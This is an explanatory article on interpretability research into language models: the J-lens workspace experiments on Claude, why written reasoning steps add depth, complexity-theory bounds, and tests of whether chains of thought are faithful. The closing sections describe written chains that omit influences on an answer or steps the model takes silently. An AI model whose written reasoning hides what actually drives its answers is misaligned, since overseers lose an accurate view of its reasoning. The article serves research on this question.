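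Swapping the intermediate result takes effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers directly. If the "ant" vector worked only because it already contained some "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Nanda thinks a related explanation is unlikely for the Claude models, in which the model represents France and Paris as two aspects of a general "Frenchness" and finds the capital of the country that makes champagne by adding "Frenchness" to "capital city" in one step. His reason is that swapping the country works much better than swapping the city in the layers between the two results.

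Some intermediate results are plans or decisions. When Sonnet 4.5 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "night", the J-lens shows "fight" before the model starts writing the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changes the end of the line from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affects the word before it. In another test, the model reads that its last choice, A, made it happy or sad, and has to choose again between A and B. The J-lens shows words like "repeat" or "switch" before the model chooses, and exchanging them reverses the choice. Nanda finds this especially convincing because he sees no reason for those words to appear there unless the model uses them.

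All these swaps use vectors that the J-lens itself selected. To see whether the J-space is really special, Gurnee and colleagues also estimated each intermediate result without the lens. They averaged the model's activity over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the resulting vector, called a probe, into a J-space part, with about 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. The table shows how often each swap changed the answer as intended, over 90 questions:

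| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 6% |

Clamping holds the relevant J-space values at their levels from an undisturbed pass. The fall from 28 to 6 percent suggests that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But clamping also keeps the original concept active, so it both prevents this and pushes the model towards its original answer. The 61 percent is stronger evidence, because the J-space part changed the answer even though the much larger remainder still pushed towards the old one.

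### Results that appear at successive depths

A two-hop question has only one intermediate result. For a longer chain, Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, which it correctly evaluates as 49. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, all begin to rise in the J-lens ranking in the early workspace layers. They separate about 71 percent of the way through the model. First 21 reaches the top, then 42 about eight percent of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers.

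The order matches the calculation, and experiments that replace activity at different layers found that each number matters at the depth where the lens shows it. Nanda emphasizes a further check, which used concept vectors estimated from average differences in activity instead of the J-lens and found the same bands of layers. He also cautions that the boundaries may be less sharp than they look. The researchers measured 25 evenly spaced layers, so a gap of eight percent is only about two measurements wide.

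Other models don't show such a neat order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports experiments with Patchscopes, which copies a vector into a different prompt and has the model express it in words. In four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 4 on average. The three intermediate results followed in reverse order, around layers 6, 13 and 19. Taken at face value, this would mean the model has the answer before the results it supposedly depends on.

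The method may explain part of the conflict, because Patchscopes runs the copied vector through the model again, and some of the chain could take place during that readout. But the reversed order is also a reason not to assume that every correct answer comes from one lookup after another. The causal evidence from Opus 4.5 is stronger for the sum tested there, and it concerns a much more capable model.

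### One concept with many readers

A chain needs only one later operation that can read the intermediate result, while broadcast requires that many operations can read the same content. Gurnee and colleagues tested for broadcast by replacing "France" with "China" in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. They made the same change each time, and the model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

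The researchers then tested swaps on 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The standard swap made the intended answer the model's first choice in 76 of 192 cases, fewer than half, and doubling the strength of the change raised this to 101. The successes support broadcast, because a vector that contained a single ready answer could not produce the intended answers to questions about both capitals and continents.

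Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Countries were the most strongly present and the easiest to swap, while number words were the most weakly present and the hardest to swap. Either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in a way that doesn't line up with the J-lens vectors for number words. So the 6 in the digit task might not pass through the J-space, even though 21 and 42 appear there in the sum.

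The model's weights also seem suited to broadcast. The part of a layer that processes each position separately amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads, the units that carry information between positions, copy J-space content especially faithfully. Disabling the 1 percent of heads that did this best removed much more of the J-space's usual content than disabling random heads did, but it changed the predicted next token at only 5 percent of positions.

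A model does not always rely on the J-space for information that is represented there. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

A second experiment used the length of a line of text, which the model has to track to know where to break the next line. While the model continues the text, the count does not appear in the J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties doesn't affect the line breaks. If someone asks for the count, it appears, and the swap changes the answer from 46 to 65. If someone asks for the first letter of the count, which requires a chain from the length to its name and then to a letter, the model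 normally answers "F", but answers "S" after the swap. The J-space therefore seems to matter when the model has to pass a result to an operation that the question specifies, but not when a practised routine can use the information directly.

### Removing the J-space

If multi-step reasoning depends on the J-space, removing its contents should damage such reasoning more than ordinary text prediction. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a band of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the model's ten most likely outputs, to avoid simply deleting the word the model was about to write.

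With the widest band, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find a passage that answers a question. Its next-token predictions at most positions in ordinary documents changed much less than its answers to two-hop questions. Anthropic says in its summary that Claude "still interacted normally" without the J-space but lost its higher-order functions.

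Removing J-lens vectors also pushed translation, summarisation, sonnet writing and the trivia quiz TriviaQA well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Many trivia questions ask for one fact, so the removal harms more than multi-step reasoning. J-lens vectors are defined as directions that lead to particular words. The researchers spared only the words likely to come next, so some of the damage may come from deleting words that the model would have needed a little later. The swaps are better evidence for chaining because they insert a specific wrong intermediate result, and the model then gives the answer that follows from it. The removal hurts performance on math problems less when the model writes out its steps.

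Gurnee and colleagues don't think the J-lens captures all of the model's workspace. It can name only concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. They can't make sense of some readouts. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate, which matters for chained tasks. In the digit task, a list containing 4, 5 and 6 would not show which number is the sum and which the model should compare it with.

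Researchers also have not yet found the mechanism that lets content into Claude's J-space. The line-length experiment shows that this mechanism is selective, because the question determines whether the count enters. In the simulated workspaces, a router did this job, and its designers could list its rules.

### Results on other models

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model. They computed the lens from only 25 short prompts, but this should matter little because Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts worked almost as well as a thousand. With the lens, they found meaningful concepts in Qwen, and swapping these concepts affected its answers in tests involving several languages. According to Nanda, there is overwhelming evidence that models have some kind of working memory.

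The experiments on multi-step reasoning went less well. Swapping the intermediate result in two-hop questions had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better, as one would expect if Qwen represented France and Paris as aspects of the same thing. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to require two separate steps. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he says may be because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. The evidence that models chain steps through the J-space still comes largely from Anthropic's experiments on its own models.

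*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) provides some independent support from models that process both images and text. A model saw a national flag and had to answer a question about the country's capital, so it needed to identify the country and then the city. In 40 such cases, changing the country alone could redirect the final answer, and changing the capital too gave better control. This support is more interesting because the study used a different lens. However, Nanda's one-step explanation is most plausible for pairs of countries and capitals.

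The way layers divide into stages may also vary between models. Nanda's team found early, middle and late stages in Qwen too, but they were less distinct than in Claude, and the middle stage seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands.

### Would any trained model have a J-space?

The computational neuroscientist Aran Nayebi objects that any trained autoregressive system, which predicts each new element from the previous ones, would have such a subspace. If so, finding one in Claude is little evidence that Claude is organised like a global workspace.

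The objection is strong against the mere existence of J-lens vectors, because anyone can compute an average Jacobian for any such network, and it will always pick out directions that affect the output. Some of the J-space's workspace-like features may also come from the averaging. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the average favours directions that many contexts share and whose effects persist from token to token. The lens should therefore tend to find widely used, long-lasting content, though under the theory this preference need not be strong. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) adds that a small share of position pairs contributes most of the Jacobian's strength, mainly pairs in which a position affects its own output and pairs involving the few positions that influence many others.

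The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a similar point in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. He argues that Gurnee and colleagues risk reducing global workspace theory to a trivial theory about reportability because they define the J-space by what the model could put into words.

Neither objection explains the result of the probe experiment. The definition of the J-space guarantees that its contents can affect what the model writes, but not that about a tenth of a concept's representation will outweigh the rest when the model uses that concept in a further step. The finding would also stand if every capable model worked the same way. Nanda expects that they do, because any model that computes in several steps has to keep the intermediate results somewhere, and a shared format lets many circuits use them.

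Nayebi's objection would matter more if the J-space looked the same in models that can't chain. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model has a J-space before assistant training, but they don't know when it first appears or how it changes with model size. The small models that guessed at birth years would make a good comparison. If they had the same bands of layers and the same amplification of J-lens vectors, those features could not be evidence of multi-step reasoning. There is already a hint of this in Qwen, which has a rough version of the layer structure but did not show the expected results for chained questions.

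### Who computes the answer

Even a successful swap can leave open which part of the system computes the answer. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, illustrate the problem with two modules, one that tracks who holds each object and one that tracks where each person is. When the system is asked where the football is, the first module could send the holder's name, and the second could look up that person's location. He and Wu call this recombination, and it is what workspace theory describes. But the first module might have learned to work out the location by itself, so that the second only passes it on, which they call relay. In both cases the system answers correctly, and cutting the connection makes it fail.

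To tell the two apart, He and Wu take a message from one situation and put it into another. In the original situation, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. After the transplant, the answer shows what the receiving module did with the message:

| Answer | What the receiving module did |
|---|---|
| Room | Ignored the message |
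| Kitchen | Passed on a finished answer |
| Hospital | Looked up Bill in its own memory |

He and Wu first applied the test to small language models whose modules can communicate only through a learned workspace. The transplant produced the third kind of answer in 97 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent without it. The transplanted message worked by changing what the receiving module looked up. When they restored that module's original memory queries but left the message in place, the model returned to its original answer in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

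Other models with a workspace behaved differently. Two that differed only in their training data scored equally well, but one passed on finished answers and the other recombined. In a third design, a single module could read all the facts, and the model hardly used its workspace. It still got 2,017 of 2,048 questions right with the broadcast switched off. Removal can also understate how much a model uses its workspace. In two models with a second route between modules, switching off the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512, respectively, but a transplanted message redirected 76 and 134 answers.

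He and Wu suggest applying their test next to the representations found by Gurnee and colleagues. The only ordinary transformer they have tried so far is the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the intermediate result was a name the model had already written down. Transplanting the internal representation of that name raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

The country swaps are partial evidence that Claude's later layers use a country as an intermediate result. The same "China" vector led to a capital, a language or a continent depending on the question, so later layers must have combined it with the requested attribute. But the vector came from the lens, not from another prompt in which the model had already computed an answer it could pass on. A stricter test could take the J-space content from a question about the language spoken in the country with the Great Wall and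 insert it into a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. "Paris" would mean that the inserted content had not changed the answer, and "Chinese" that the model had passed on the answer to the first question. Only "Beijing" would show that later layers had used the country as an intermediate result.

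## Writing steps down and reading them back

A model that has to answer immediately can only chain as many steps as fit into its layers. Writing removes this limit, because each token the model writes becomes an input to the next pass.

### How writing adds depth

The computation is like a grid with a column for each position in the text and a row for each layer. During a pass, each step of a route through the grid moves up at least one row, so with L layers a route has at most L steps. A longer prompt adds columns, which lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't make the longest route any longer.

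A written token connects the top of one column to the bottom of the next, so a route can climb all L layers, return to the bottom through the token, and climb again. If the model writes T tokens, including the answer, the longest route has about L × T steps. A model with 80 layers has at most 80 steps in a row if it answers at once, and 8,000 if the answer is its hundredth token. This is an upper limit on useful depth, because a token that would have been the same whatever the earlier passes had computed, such as the "of" in a stock phrase, carries no result forward.

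In the digit task, suppose this model finishes the addition at layer 35 and its only comparison circuit starts at layer 25. In a single pass, that circuit has to start with the 4, which favours "smaller". If the model writes the 6 first, the circuit can use it in the next pass.

A model could add a list of numbers in a single pass, but writing down the running totals makes every step easy and lets the model use the same circuit each time. To add 3 + 8 + 5 + 1 + 9 + 2 + 7 + 4, it can write 11, 16, 17, 26, 28, 35 and 39. This takes seven additions in a row, each of a total and one digit, and the same layers can do all of them. In a single pass, the model could instead add the numbers in pairs to get 11, 6, 11 and 11, add those in pairs to get 17 and 22, and then add those to get 39. This takes only three rounds, and a list of a thousand numbers would take ten. The additions don't have to be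 done one after another, although people do them that way on paper.

Keeping track of a shuffle is harder to do in parallel. With five cups in a row and a list of instructions for rearranging them, the order of the instructions matters. Swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order. A model can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, but the number of rounds this takes grows with the length of the list, and nobody knows how to do the task for arbitrarily long lists with a fixed number of layers.

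Zhiyuan Li and colleagues used a task of this kind in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). Small transformers had to work out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20 percent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. When models wrote down the combined result after each rearrangement, accuracy was much higher, especially for models with few layers. The depth argument predicts this pattern, because a model with few layers gains the most from running its written results through those layers again.

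### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists make the argument precise by studying what happens as inputs get longer while the number of layers stays the same. The relevant class is TC0, the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates at most polynomial in the input length. The gates can compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, and attention can combine information from many positions at once, much as a majority gate combines many inputs.

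According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought tend to place them inside TC0. Researchers usually assume that the model computes with limited precision, for instance with a number of digits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Adding a long list of numbers is one problem in TC0.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), worked out how the power of a transformer grows with the number of steps it may write. The table combines their results with two others, for an input of n symbols:

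| Written steps | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | All regular languages, but nothing beyond context-sensitive languages |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

L is the class of problems a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Regular languages are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal conditions can recognise, such as whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Context-sensitive languages need memory proportional to the input's length. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which covers most everyday algorithms. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises Merrill and Sabharwal's result for P, and the overview gives the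 result for unlimited steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that L is fairly close to TC0, so a few written steps may not help much on a long problem. They suggest that many sequential reasoning problems need a number of steps proportional to the input's length.

The proofs typically have the transformer simulate a Turing machine, writing one token per step to record the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. A Turing machine can overwrite a square of its tape, but a language model can only add to the end of its text, so before each step it has to work out what the current square contains. It can add up all the recorded moves to find the machine's position, then look for the last token written when the machine was at that position. Attention can do both, since it can average over the earlier text and pick out a single item. Each step takes a fixed number of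 layers, however long the calculation gets.

Li and colleagues use circuits instead, and prove that a constant-depth transformer can simulate any circuit with T(n) gates, for polynomial T, by writing T(n) tokens. Each token can hold the output of one gate. To compute the next gate, the model looks up the outputs that feed into it and applies a single operation. Because those outputs are already written down, a gate a thousand levels deep is no harder to compute than one at the start. The theorem allows a different transformer for each input length, which makes it a little less practical than it sounds.

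*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Guhao Feng and colleagues, 2023) studied problems closer to ordinary mathematics, including arithmetic expressions with brackets. The researchers proved that a transformer of constant size can solve these by writing out the steps, while a model of fixed depth that answers directly would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression. This is compatible with the finding that Claude Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 without writing anything, because that expression has only three operations and the theorem concerns expressions that grow without limit.

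These theorems describe a trend in which any fixed stack of layers eventually has too little depth as problems get longer, while written steps keep adding more. They don't show that a particular model must fail at a particular question, because all real inputs are finite. A model with 80 layers can use many shortcuts on short problems.

### Assumptions after the results of 2026

Most of these comparisons also depend on an assumption that complexity theorists believe but have not proved. TC0 lies inside L, which lies inside P, and the assumption is that the larger classes contain more problems. If TC0 turned out to equal P, the theorems would no longer show that writing lets a transformer solve anything new. Feng and colleagues must similarly assume that TC0 differs from NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's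 length.

Li and colleagues prove, without any such assumption, that polynomially many written steps make a model strictly more powerful if its numbers have a fixed precision, however long the input. Without those steps, such a model can solve only problems in AC0, which is like TC0 but without majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot decide whether a long string contains an even number of 1s, which a model can do easily with written steps. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the proof of an advantage again depends on the belief that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits.

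These assumptions need rechecking because AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that on October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems in mathematics. One of the results listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) is that L = RL = BPL, which means that random numbers do not let a computer with logarithmic memory solve more problems. This result does not settle whether L is larger than TC0, and the list has no heading for a separation of TC0 from NC1 or P.

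Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). The theorems about transformers still hold because they compare much smaller classes and do not use the hypothesis. But many researchers had built on it because it seemed safe, and its failure is a reason to be somewhat less confident that TC0 is smaller than P.

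A result from late November looks more relevant because it concerns circuit size. Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. This means that some easily described polynomials cannot be computed by polynomial-size circuits that add and multiply. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not carry over to ordinary circuits, which may be much more powerful, and that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. The case for written steps therefore still rests on the same unproved assumptions.

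The assumptions could be proved soon, though experts disagree about the prospects for lower bounds. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Scott Aaronson was shocked that OpenAI could prove a lower bound on the time needed to multiply matrices, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. He now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow writes that he sees no good approach to that problem and does not expect a proof in his lifetime. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave open whether TC0 equals P.

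### How many steps a problem needs

The same theory gives lower bounds on the number of steps a model has to write. The simplest case is parity, the question of whether a string has an even number of 1s. A model can solve it by reading the string from left to right and writing "even" or "odd" after each symbol, which takes n steps for a string of length n.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a transformer with ordinary attention and fixed precision that writes only about log n steps is still confined to AC0. Parity is outside AC0, so such a model cannot compute it. For a string of a million symbols, log n is about 20, so the model would write 20 steps, or some fixed multiple of 20, which is far fewer than a million.

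In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Alireza Amiri and colleagues (2025) closed most of this gap for a simplified type of transformer, in which attention reads from the single position with the highest weight instead of a weighted mixture. Such a model needs a number of steps proportional to n to compute parity. Handling, say, ten symbols per step reduces that number only by a constant factor. Real models use weighted mixtures, so the bound does not apply to them directly.

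Parity is also in TC0, because a circuit with majority gates can count the 1s. But Amiri and colleagues note that in practice transformers seem to need written steps even for parity and multiplication. The classes in the table show what is possible with the best weights, which training may not find.

### A narrow channel and a wide one

A written token can carry very little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token conveys at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. A residual stream vector with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. Much of that space may hold nothing useful, but the vector can still carry far more than the token.

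A token usually conveys far less than 17 bits. One that the model predicted with a probability of 90 percent conveys only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. In the digit task, the 6 conveys no new information in this sense, because it follows from the 4 and the instruction. Writing it is still useful because the next pass does not have to work it out. Tokens in a chain of thought often matter because of the computation they save.

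The small size of a token limits what a model can pass on. If the model is unsure whether a sum is 6 or 7, it has to write one of them, and the token does not show how close the decision was. Writing down a product such as 162,792 (357 × 456) may take several tokens, and therefore several passes. An impression that has no short name may be difficult to write at all.

However, the token is not the only thing that later passes can use. Attention also reads vectors that the model computed at earlier positions, and systems normally store these instead of computing them again. So the information in a model travels by three routes:

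| Route | What it carries | Where it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Up the layers | The whole vector | A higher layer at the same position |
| Attention | Stored vectors from any earlier position | A higher layer at a later position |
| A written token | One token, at most about 17 bits | The bottom layer at the next position |

The first two routes can carry a lot, but only to higher layers. If layer 60 produced the 6 and also encoded 7 as a close second, layers above 60 can retrieve that information at the next position. Lower layers can use only the written 6.

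Writing therefore rounds less thoroughly than mental calculation does in Dehaene's account. A language model also commits to a symbol, and every layer of the next pass starts from that symbol. But the stored vectors keep some of the evidence behind the choice, and the higher layers can still use it to detect a possible error.

### Two dimensions of time

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues describe a transformer as having two dimensions of time. One runs through the layers, which refine the model's understanding of the current position in a fixed number of steps. The other runs along the text, where attention brings in material from earlier positions. The brain separates the two less cleanly because its loops both refine current perception and maintain earlier information.

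They argue that depth can replace such loops for a short time. A loop that runs for ten cycles applies one operation ten times, and a stack of ten layers can do the same if each layer performs that operation. The layers can also differ from one another, so within those ten steps the stack can do everything the loop can and more. But the loop can then run for another cycle, while the model has to write something down to continue past its last layer.

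Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing and rereading tokens may count as one way a model computes with its workspace. On this view, the workspace can take any number of steps in a row, but at regular intervals everything has to pass through a single token. A person can develop a thought over many cycles without putting it into words. Some researchers try to give models the same ability with loops that pass vectors instead of words.

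A person's working memory holds only a few items and loses them within seconds, so the workspace has to keep refreshing whatever a later step will need. In a language model, the vectors are stored, and attention can retrieve any earlier representation without loss, provided that a lower layer computed it. The model can drop the 4 from its J-space while it works on something else and bring it back a hundred tokens later.

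People may have something comparable. Some theories of working memory hold that the brain can keep an item in short-lived changes to the connections between neurons, without the neurons firing, until a cue reactivates it. The pointers in Zylberberg and colleagues' neural counter briefly store numbers this way. Attention in transformers is mathematically related to this kind of memory.

Gurnee and colleagues expect the contents of a model's workspace to jump around more from token to token than a person's would from moment to moment, because the model does not have to hold on to anything. But their measurements show some continuity. In the middle layers, the concept at the top of the J-lens ranking is often still at the top a few positions later, much more often than chance would predict. The model therefore seems to keep a topic active even though it may not need to. This continuity largely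 disappears in the early and final layers.

### When the J-space is damaged

If a model can hold an intermediate result either in its J-space or in its written output, then damaging the J-space should hurt its performance less when it writes out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems that usually take several steps of arithmetic. The model either answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first. In both conditions, they removed J-space content in the same way as for the two-hop questions.

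After the removal, performance fell substantially less when the model wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in its J-space. Their interpretation fits how the removal works. The researchers can delete a "21" from the middle layers, but they don't change the text, so every later pass can read the written "21" and process it again in the early layers.

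The method favours the written condition, though, because the researchers did not remove from the model's J-space the words it was most likely to write next. When the model is about to write an intermediate result, that result is one of those words, so it stays. When the model answers directly, the same result is not about to be written and can be removed. Part of the contrast may come from this exemption. In a sense this is the researchers' own point, since writing turns an intermediate result into an output. But the experiment does not show how well the model could produce each written step if the result were missing from its J-space.

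Writing also makes each pass easier, as the running totals do in the long sum. A model with a damaged J-space may still add two small numbers, because that hardly requires the J-space, but fail at a problem that needs four operations in a row. Both explanations could be true. To tell how much each contributes, researchers could compare how often the damaged model gets the final answer right when it is given correct written steps and when it has to write them itself. Whether a model's answer depends on the steps it has written is a separate question.

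### Learning to check and turn back

The theorems about written steps show that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that the theorems do not show that a transformer can learn to use the steps well, and suggest studying whether methods such as reinforcement learning help. To use the steps well, a model has to write correct steps, choose useful ones, notice mistakes and recover from them.

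Recovery matters because long chains fail often even when each step is reliable, as in the spiking network's additions. If each step is right with a probability p of 98 percent, a chain of 50 steps succeeds only 36 percent of the time. Now suppose that the model checks each step, notices a share d of its mistakes, and tries those steps again until it finds nothing wrong. If it never rejects a correct step, each step ends up right with probability

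p′ = p / (1 − (1 − p)d)

If the model detects 80 percent of its mistakes, p′ is about 99.6 percent, and the whole chain succeeds 82 percent of the time. The model repeats less than one step on average, although the checks also take tokens. The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Checking helps less if the model makes the same mistake again, which it may well do.

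A model cannot erase a mistake from its text as a Turing machine can from its tape. If it writes that 4 plus 2 is 7, it can only add a correction, and later passes must use the correction and ignore the 7, which is still in their input. So a model backtracks in a chain of thought by writing something like "wait, that is wrong" and continuing from an earlier point.

Reinforcement learning can encourage such behaviour without anyone marking the individual steps. In a common version, a model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer a computer can check. Each solution gets a reward r, for instance 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the average for that group:

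A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The method makes every token in a solution more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose a model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for the right solutions and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If solutions that contain "wait, that is wrong" at a suitable moment succeed more often than others, the model will gradually write it more often at such moments. The method is crude because it also rewards any pointless steps in a successful solution.

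In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a model called R1-Zero, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text and giving it no worked solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. During training, its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to re-examine earlier steps and try other approaches, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format.

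Training of this kind probably strengthens habits that the model already has to some degree. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave two models of similar size the same training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more than Llama. Before the training, Qwen already tended to check its work and backtrack, and Llama rarely did. When the researchers first showed Llama examples of these behaviours, it improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as ones with correct answers, which suggests that Llama lacked the habit of checking more than it lacked knowledge of arithmetic.

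A 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues suggests what might guide the choice of the next step inside a model. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the J-lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done" while the model was writing the numbers, though these words appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The model therefore keeps track of its progress in a form that a reader of the text cannot see, and this could help it decide whether to continue or stop. The researchers do not report testing this by swapping "halfway" and "done" to see whether the model would stop early.

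The researchers also compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After this training, the J-space contained signs that the model was monitoring itself. For example, "damn" appeared when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, and "BUT" appeared when the researchers had started its reply with words that went against its preferences. A model would need a signal of this kind to turn back after a mistake. But assistant training includes much more than reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and it is unclear which part produced the signals or whether they ever cause a correction.

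Another experiment by the same team suggests that training a model to write something can also change how it behaves when it doesn't write it. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. When the researchers removed these representations, most of the improvement disappeared. If the same holds for reasoning, which nobody seems to have tested, a model that learns to write out its checks may also start to make some of them silently. Its written chain would then leave out some of the steps it takes.

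## Whether the written steps carry the reasoning

A model that writes "6" and then "larger" has chained two operations only if it used the written 6 to reach "larger". It might instead have worked out the answer while reading the question and written the 6 because worked solutions usually include such a line. The text looks the same in both cases, so researchers change the written steps and check whether the answer changes.

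Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. A chain can be unfaithful because the model would have given the same answer without it. It can also produce the answer but leave out something that influenced the answer, such as a suggestion in the prompt. Chaining through text fails only in the first case, because a step that leaves out an influence can still pass its result to the next step.

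### Changing a 7 to a 4

Suppose a model is asked to add 2 to 5 and multiply the result by 3. It writes 5 + 2 = 7 and would normally go on to answer 21. An experimenter changes the 7 to a 4, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue.

| What the model writes next | Answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 | 12 | It used the written number |
| 7 × 3 | 21 | It silently bypassed the written number |
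| "Wait, 5 + 2 is 7", then 7 × 3 | 21 | It noticed the error and corrected it |
| 5 × 3 | 15 | The edit disrupted the calculation |

An answer of 12 is strong evidence that the model used the written number, because the question alone doesn't lead there. An answer of 21 is harder to interpret, because the model can still read the question and add 5 and 2 again, and the stored vectors from just before the edited number may still contain the 7. A person who spots a misprint in a worked solution will often correct it too, even if she relies on the printed steps when they are right.

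The test works best when a wrong step leads to one specific wrong answer. If the final question were whether the result is larger than five, a model whose reasoning was merely disrupted by the edit would give the predicted answer half the time by chance.

### The tests of 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out four tests that later studies still build on. They ran the tests on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged only four sentences.

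The first test was to cut each chain short after every sentence and ask the model for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences probably did not determine it. On algebra word problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time, but on three sets of science questions it did so less than 10 percent of the time. The model got 96 percent of the easiest science questions right with or without a chain, whereas on algebra the chain raised accuracy from 28 to 43 percent. A chain can also affect answers without improving them much. On questions from a Chinese civil service exam, cutting the chain short often changed the answer, yet the full chain raised accuracy by only about one point.

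In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. The eight tasks ranked in almost the same order as before. The third test checked whether the wording held hidden information. A model that could not see the question paraphrased the chain, and accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording probably didn't help.

In the last test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with rows of dots. These filler tokens gave the model more positions to compute at but no written results, and they did not improve its performance.

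The team also varied the difficulty directly by having models of several sizes add between 2 and 16 numbers. The chain changed the answer more often when there were more numbers to add and when the model was smaller. A smaller model may therefore need to write out steps that a larger model can skip.

### When the task is too hard to do without writing

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, repeated the test with wrong steps on three newer and smaller models. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step early, midway or late in the chain, and had the model continue. The table shows how often this led to a wrong answer:

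| Model | School math | Exam questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
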